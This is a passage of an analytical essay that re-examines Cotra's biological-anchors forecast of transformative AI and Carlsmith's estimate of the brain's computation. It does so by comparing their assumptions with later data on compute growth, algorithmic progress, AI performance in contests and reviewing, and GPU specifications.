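- All of evolution: 4 × 10^6 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 4 × 10^43 FLOP

These objections apply directly to the brain-compute inputs, but they barely change the forecast because the evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight and its estimate is already far above the overall median.

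A less noticed objection concerns Cotra's estimate of how much less efficient the AI designs of 2020 were than the brain. Cotra's reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 GPU. As Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422*, a reader named David Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these had little to do with AI algorithms, so the same comparison would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

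Schneider-Joseph was discussing an estimate that human designs were "~2.5 OOM worse", or about 300 times worse. Cotra's factor for running a brain-sized model was only ten, but it rests partly on the same comparison and has the same weakness. If algorithms improve every year, an estimate of their efficiency in 2020 should depend on evidence from around 2020. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

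### More weight on a single lifetime

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thought the lifetime anchor deserved far more weight than the 5% Cotra gave it. He expected researchers to work out how the brain learns and write a program that learns in a similar way. Such a program could learn from about as much experience as a child gets, so training it would take roughly the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the length of a childhood.

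Byrnes's objection relies on the brain figure more heavily than Cotra's forecast does. Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor multiplies the literal total of 10^24 FLOP by thousands, both to allow for wasteful methods and because nobody had yet succeeded. Someone who expects a brain-like learning program has much less reason to adjust for wasteful methods. The lack of success isn't good evidence against this view either, because it could mean that nobody has found the program.

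Training runs have since gone well past 10^24 FLOP. That counts against the idea that a lifetime's computation would be enough with the methods of the early 2020s, but Byrnes's claim was about methods that nobody had. No date follows from his argument, because if computation is a minor obstacle, the timing depends on how soon someone discovers the right program.

### A much more expensive brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) disagreed with the brain figure itself. They wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest Open Philanthropy ran to find challenges to its views on AI. They discussed Carlsmith's review and Cotra's forecast, but estimated that matching the brain would take 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central figure.

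They also set a demanding standard. Transformative AGI had to perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so an AI system that could do everything but cost more than the workers it replaced would not count. That makes the cost of running the system crucial. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and with her assumption that the price halves every 2.5 years, an hour of brain-level computation would cost:

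| Brain figure | Cost per hour in 2020 | Cost per hour in 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $36 | 6 cents |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | $3.6 million | $6,100 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | $36 million | $61,000 |

The running cost stops being an obstacle long before 2043 under Carlsmith's figure, but with theirs, AI is too expensive to compete with almost any human worker unless software can do the same work with far less computation than the brain uses.

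This last condition is a serious problem for their argument. To show that AGI will be too expensive, they have to show both that the brain does a lot of computing and that no cheaper program could do the same tasks. Carlsmith's review doesn't support the second claim, because it sets no lower bound on how much computing the tasks require.

Their figure is also hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply, which could erase at most 7 to 70 bits per FLOP at that rate. The brain would have to compute almost as efficiently as physics allows, but its known signalling uses vastly more energy than the physical minimum. Much smaller networks have also replaced the network model of a single neuron that once suggested 10^21.

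Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were nevertheless more sympathetic than Cotra to the lifetime anchor. Multiplying their brain figure by her 10^9 seconds gives 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP for training, far below her overall median of about 3 × 10^34. Their pessimism about computation is therefore more about running the system than training it.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" reaches its estimate by multiplying the probabilities of many steps, not just those involving cost. The first is a 60% chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms in time. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. One reader doubted that the later probabilities assumed this, because some seemed to include the risk of the algorithms failing again.

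### What the model assumed and what happened

The other half of Cotra's forecast, which covers how fast affordable computation grows, can now be checked against six years of data. Most of the checking comes from two later pieces of work. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of her model in which AI speeds up AI research, and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI, and Alexander used that comparison to judge Cotra's inputs as well.

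| Input | Cotra's assumption | Outcome, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Close to the assumption |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years | Close to the assumption |
| Length of training runs | Not treated separately | Added to the growth |
| Physical computation | Follows from price and spending | Grew 3.6 times a year |
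| Algorithms | Computation needed halves every two to three years | Computation needed fell to a third each year |

Cotra's assumptions about price and spending imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Alexander gives about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020, and growth of 3.6 times a year would raise that to 6 × 10^25 by 2025. This rough extrapolation, based on a rounded starting point and an average growth rate, suggests that her forecast of physical computation for 2025 was, if anything, a little high.

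Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. Over five years, an efficiency gain of about 30% a year multiplies the value of a given amount of computation by 4, while a gain of 200% a year multiplies it by about 240. That difference is large enough to outweigh any overestimate of physical computation and leave her forecast for 2025 about nine times too low.

#### How the algorithmic estimate went wrong

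Cotra took a halving time of 16 months from a study of image classifiers and lengthened it to two to three years. According to Alexander, later research showed that the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold depending on the task. The programs in Cotra's source only had to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. That had become easy, and progress on harder tasks at the frontier was much faster.

The adjustment accounts for only part of the error, since even a 16-month halving time corresponds to a gain of 68% a year, far below 200%.

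Several critics had identified this weakness before the data were available. Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's rate implied only about a fiftyfold gain in efficiency since 2006, which he argued would mean that someone with 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing power could reproduce any achievement of 2021. The blogger Nostalgebraist mostly criticised the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but added that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted faster progress. He also thought the forecast was overconfident because it used single values for key rates instead of ranges.

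Some readers suspected a social cause for the error. *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion under Alexander's post, begins with the suggestion that Cotra's date had to sound reasonable, and that she might have adjusted something else if the algorithmic rate had been right. A defender replied that she could not have chosen another rate because only one study existed. In fact, Cotra also knew of an earlier survey of six fields by Katja Grace, but she reported that it pointed to similar or slower progress, with halving times of 13 to 36 months, so using it would not have corrected the error. Nobody can rule out social pressure, but the published evidence is enough to explain the error.

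#### Which input moves the date

A simple calculation of when someone could afford the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the amount needed with 2020 algorithms, shows how much each correction matters. To represent Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, it assumes that the computing needed halves every 2.5 years. It also keeps her limit on spending at 1% of the largest economy's output.

| Inputs corrected | Year the training run becomes affordable |
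|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Physical computation only | 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 2032 |
| Both | 2031 |

Correcting physical computation alone doesn't change the date, because spending reaches the limit before 2044 either way. Correcting algorithms alone brings the date forward by 12 years. The date in the last row is close to 2030, which Alexander reports Crox got by putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model.

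Cotra's model was further off for the years after 2025 than Alexander's summary suggests. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation (physical computation multiplied by the gain from algorithms) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it grew by a factor of 10.7. But 3.6 is also his figure for the actual growth of physical computation, and Cotra's settings for those years imply that effective computation would grow by a factor of only about 2.5 a year.

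These corrected dates aren't reliable predictions. They assume the growth of the early 2020s continues, and a run on that schedule would cost roughly $70 billion in 2031. One commenter on Alexander's post argued that a fall in investment would stop companies building new chip factories, so the amount of computing power added each year would level off. Alexander's evidence about algorithms is also second-hand, and the rate varies so much between tasks that it is hard to apply to one nobody has achieved.

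### Was the brain figure wrong too?

Growth data can't show whether an estimate of the brain's computing power is right. Forecasters can compare a predicted price with the real one, but nobody has measured how many FLOP/s the brain's tasks require. Alexander thought Cotra's anchors fit "nicely" with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression, and many different brain figures would fit it.

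The data show that the forecast could have missed even if the brain figure was right, and that an error in the figure matters less than it seemed to in 2020. Under Cotra's assumptions, a tenfold increase in the figure multiplies the training requirement by 63 and delays a date around 2050 by seven years. If effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, the delay is less than two years.

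An error in the brain figure changes the requirement by a fixed factor, while an error in the rate of algorithmic progress grows every year. After five years, the error in the rate had already produced a gap of about 60 times, nearly as large as the effect of a tenfold error in the brain figure. Yet Carlsmith put far more effort into estimating the brain figure than Cotra put into estimating algorithmic progress.

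Cotra gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that Alexander now considers the current median. That is a poor result, but it doesn't refute her forecast, because she left some probability on early dates and transformative AI hasn't arrived. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to 2040. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting earlier dates were only partly right. He argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before 2050. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly, but Yudkowsky had expected researchers to find something better.

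### What forecasters use now

In 2020 forecasters had few direct measurements of how close AI was to replacing skilled workers, so comparing AI with the brain was an attractive substitute. They can now measure what AI systems do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Other forecasters follow AI companies' revenue, or how much faster programmers and researchers work with AI.

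Cotra's training horizon is the amount of experience behind each unit of feedback in training. METR's similarly named time horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, measured by how long they take people. Alexander confuses the two when he argues that the short-horizon anchor must be wrong because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and the world hasn't been transformed. A developer could train a model with feedback every few seconds and find that it can work for hours. METR's results are evidence about what models can do, but they don't show how much feedback a transformative model would need.

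Forecasts based on task length depend heavily on the growth rate. In the discussion under Alexander's post, a commenter put the horizon at about six hours, doubling every five months, and expected it to reach months or years of work within five years. But at that rate it would reach about 12 years of full-time work, while doubling every seven months would bring it to just over one year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would produce an absurd horizon of more than 4,000 working years. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) says that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

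This kind of forecast doesn't require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, but forecasters must choose a threshold for how long a task AI has to manage before it transforms the economy or takes over AI research. According to Alexander, the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed a few weeks to a few months for AI research. This threshold has the same role as Cotra's training requirement and also rests on judgement, but progress towards it is measured much better.

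Davidson's model grew out of Cotra's, so Crox's recalculation still depends indirectly on Cotra's estimate of how much computation training requires, and therefore on Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

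## Comparing the figure with AI systems built since 2020

AI systems that do human tasks are more direct evidence about the 10^15 FLOP/s figure than the track record of Cotra's forecast. If a program does one of these tasks as well as a person, the FLOP/s it runs on are enough for that task.

### The cost of running a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by a number and adds the result to a total. That makes two operations per parameter:

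FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describes a model with published weights, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion at a time. Running it takes:

- Per token: 2 × 4.9 × 10^10 = about 10^11 FLOP
- At 100 tokens a second: about 10^13 FLOP/s

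This is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure and equals the bottom of his mechanistic range, even though the model works much faster than a person reads. At a human reading speed of three or four words a second, or roughly five tokens, the model would use about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was 10^16, or 20,000 times as much.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates the current token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The older model must therefore use at least 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token at that length. The formula would give less than 10^11 for the older model, because it has fewer active parameters than the new one. The actual figure is at least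 3.6 times higher.

The figure of 10^13 FLOP/s also covers only one stream of text. Developers often have a model make many attempts at once and keep the best, which multiplies the FLOP/s. A long chain of reasoning doesn't raise the FLOP/s much, apart from attention, but it uses up time. The simplest way to account for both is to work out how many tokens a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro could process on 10^15 FLOP/s in the time that Carlsmith allowed for each of his three example tasks:

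| Task | Time allowed | Total FLOP | Tokens at 10^11 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a complex software problem | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^18 | 36 million |
| Get a perfect Putnam score | 6 hours | 2.2 × 10^19 | 220 million |
| Referee a paper submitted to *Nature* | 1 week | 6 × 10^20 | 6 billion |

Carlsmith chose the software and refereeing tasks before GPT-3's results came out, so he didn't pick them to suit later language models.

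### A software problem within an hour

The clearest results come from programming contests, where the rules set a time limit and a computer checks the answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points out of 600. The top human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

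The underlying model has 55 billion active parameters, so it takes 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The system repeatedly generates, tests and improves many different solutions, so it uses much more computation in total than a single stream would. It would stay within 10^15 FLOP/s if all its attempts together processed fewer than about 9,000 tokens a second.

An OpenAI system did even better against stronger opponents at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, which OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems in a seven-hour contest, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved three quickly but needed about three hours for the fourth and longer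 for the fifth. Missing a one-hour limit on the last two hardly counts against it, since the best human programmers couldn't meet that limit either. But OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or how many attempts it made, so the result can't be converted into FLOP/s.

Programmers usually change large existing programs rather than write short, self-contained solutions like those to contest problems. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. DeepSeek-AI reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed 80.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 55.4% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The model could take up to 500 steps and use a context of up to 512,000 tokens. Excluding attention, processing that many tokens once takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, less than 2% of the hour's allowance.

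The first score is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes scores too high.

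A smaller model in the same series, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and scored 79.0% and 52.6% on the two sets. The larger model uses nearly four times as much computation per token, but this made little difference to the scores. It made more difference on another test, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The smaller model scored 56.9% on that test and the larger one 67.9%.

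### A perfect score on the Putnam

The Putnam has twelve problems worth ten points each. In 2025 the best human score was 110 and the median was 2, so Carlsmith's example sets a standard far beyond most entrants. AI systems have now met or nearly met that standard, though some used an enormous amount of search.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 118 on the 2024 problems, with mathematicians grading the proofs. The best human score that year was 90. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,160 proofs and checks. If no proof passed all its checks, the model wrote and checked 512 improved proofs, for up to 16 rounds.

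Suppose each proof or check averages 10,000 tokens and each token takes 10^11 FLOP, which is slightly generous because the model has fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To finish all twelve problems in six hours, it would need:

- First round only: 12 × 4,160 × 10^4 × 10^11 ÷ 21,600 = 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- All 16 further rounds on every problem: about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

On these assumptions, even the cheapest case is above Carlsmith's central figure.

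Later systems search more selectively. Several write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro break each problem into smaller claims, prove them separately and reuse the ones it had proved. The system solved all twelve of the 2025 problems within two attempts. The reported times total 822 minutes, but no problem took more than 122, so a developer could meet the six-hour limit by running the problems at the same time.

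LEAP used about 28 million tokens, well under the 220 million in the table above. Google hasn't disclosed the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the token count shows how large it could be:

2.2 × 10^19 FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10^7 tokens × 2) = about 390 billion active parameters

If the model is smaller than that, and the count includes everything it read and wrote, 10^15 FLOP/s was enough apart from attention.

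*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to solve eleven of the twelve problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied a starting proof in ordinary language for four of these, so the small model solved the other seven by itself. Those seven came from a larger run on 672 past Putnam problems, which cost an average of $0.44 per problem. If the price of computation has halved every 2.5 years from Cotra's 2020 figure, as she assumed, $0.44 buys about 2 × 10^17 FLOP in 2026. Using that much computation on each of twelve problems, over six hours in total, comes to roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate is reliable only if DeepSeek charges about what the computation costs.

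At the other extreme, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists a budget of ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip for each problem that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 attempted. On that budget, attempting twelve problems in six hours would take 480 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the total would be about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

| System | Putnam result | FLOP/s to finish in six hours |
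|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, unaided | 7 of 12 problems (2025) | About 10^14, judging by price |
| LEAP | 12 of 12 (2025) | Below 10^15 if Gemini 3.1 Pro has under 390 billion active parameters |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 118 of 120 points (2024) | 2 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12 problems (2025) | Up to 7 × 10^16 |

DeepSeek-AI also reports a perfect 120 on the 2025 problems, using both ordinary and formal reasoning with "substantial compute scaling". The 10^13 FLOP/s for a single stream of DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore can't be the computing power used to get that result.

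These results don't quite meet Carlsmith's terms. He specified newly written problems, but solutions to both contests were public before the tests. The Lean systems also started from statements that someone had already translated from English. Chung and colleagues also tried their system on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after all their models' training cutoffs. It solved three of the six problems, each with a starting proof from Gemini 3.1 Pro. That contest isn't directly comparable with the Putnam, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the earlier results.

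### Refereeing a paper for *Nature*

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI reviews with the official human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

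On a combined measure of all three, a reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Reviewers based on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference from the top-rated human. Carlsmith asked only for a review as good as an average referee's, so all three AI reviewers appear to meet his standard.

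Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. This favours the AI reviewers, because a reviewer who can list only a few points is likely to leave out the weakest. The sampled papers were also easier than random submissions to *Nature*. Only two of the 82 came from *Nature*, and all had been accepted, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that deserves rejection.

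All three models are closed, and their developers haven't disclosed how much computation they use. But at 10^15 FLOP/s, even a model with 5 trillion active parameters, about 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could process 60 million tokens in a week. The main text of these papers averaged about 9,000 words, so that is enough to process a paper's main text thousands of times.

Some evidence also comes from a model of known size. Kim and colleagues turned their experts' criteria into an automatic test, on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model that takes 10^11 FLOP per token, scored 48.5%. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 41.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5%. The open model is close to the best closed models at this task, at least as far as an automatic test can measure.

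### Where people are still ahead

Kim and colleagues concluded that AI reviewers should complement human ones rather than replace them. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They often didn't know the conventions of a specialised field, lost track of material spread over several files, or treated small problems as serious ones. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a panel of AI reviewers would find fewer different problems than its size suggests.

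Keeping track of a lot of material is a more general weakness. DeepSeek-AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro retrieved information reliably from texts up to 128,000 tokens long, but less well from longer ones. This weakness matters for jobs that last weeks or months, far longer than the 16 hours METR's tests can reliably measure.

People also learn during a long job, whereas a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro can use notes and earlier text but normally keeps the same parameters while it works. DeepSeek-AI lists that kind of continuous learning as future work. Carlsmith's figure for the brain includes learning, so comparing it with the computing power needed to run a trained model leaves out part of what he counted.

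All the systems above take in text or files and produce text, so they provide no evidence about physical tasks. Carlsmith's claim also covers the brain's part in tasks such as cooking a meal or repairing a roof. No robot can yet do the range of physical work that an ordinary adult can. Poor hands or sensors could explain some of this gap, but so could missing software or too little computing power.

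A failure alone can't show which of these caused it. Ginsburg gives an example in which the cause was clearly software. A model with only 3 billion active parameters scored 130 points on the 2025 informatics olympiad, and further training raised its score to 291 without changing its size. Letting it test and improve its solutions raised the score to 468, enough for a gold medal. Before the extra training, someone might have concluded that 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token was far too little for the task. Kung and colleagues saw an even larger change on the Putnam. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 2025 problems in 128 separate attempts at each, but solved all of them when it worked within LEAP.

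Successes are more informative, but each one covers only a single task, and Carlsmith's claim would be false if even one task needed more than 10^15 FLOP/s. So far, AI systems have succeeded mostly at tasks that are given as text and have answers that are easy to check. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily, which may explain the success better than any difference in how much computation the tasks need. None of these systems models the brain neuron by neuron, so the results also don't show how many FLOP/s such a model would need.

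### A V100 and a newer chip

Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s took ten V100s when Carlsmith wrote, but one newer chip is now enough. The table uses rounded figures from the specifications for the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024 and has since followed with newer models.

| | V100 | B200 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s at 16-bit precision | 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 20 times |
| Memory | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 1.9 × 10^11 bytes | 6 times |
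| Memory bandwidth | 10^12 bytes/s | 8 × 10^12 bytes/s | 8 times |
| Power | 300 W | 1,000 W | 3 times |

About 200 Nvidia B200 GPUs match the 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s of Fugaku, the billion-dollar supercomputer in Carlsmith's comparison, although Fugaku's figure is for much more precise arithmetic.

Arithmetic has improved far more than memory, so a chip is now more likely to run short of memory or bandwidth first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how large the difference can be. It stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, and the chip has to read the active ones from memory for every token. One stream of 100 tokens a second would need at least:

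- Arithmetic: 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.5% of what a B200 can do
- Bandwidth: 4.9 × 10^10 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 × 10^12 bytes/s, or 30%
- Memory: 1.6 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^11 bytes, or 420%

Storing the model therefore takes at least five B200s, although a single B200 provides 200 times the computing speed the model needs. The ten V100s with a combined rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s could hold less than half of it.

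Operators can use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by processing many streams together, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for several tokens. A B200 can do about 250 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, but a single stream uses only about 4, so roughly 60 tokens would have to share each reading to keep the arithmetic units busy. A model like this one needs even more streams, since different tokens use different parameters. Sixty attempts at a Putnam problem can share readings in this way, but the tokens in one long chain of reasoning can't, because each depends on the one before.

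Connections between chips may be less of an obstacle. DeepSeek-AI calculated that its model does about 6,100 FLOP for every byte sent between chips. At that ratio, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need links that carry about 1.6 × 10^11 bytes a second, and even a V100 has links roughly twice that fast.

Memory would be a much larger problem for a network the size of the brain. At one byte per synapse, storing 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take about 500 to 5,000 B200s. Together, these chips would provide 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, at least 1,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and most of that capacity would go unused if his figure is right.
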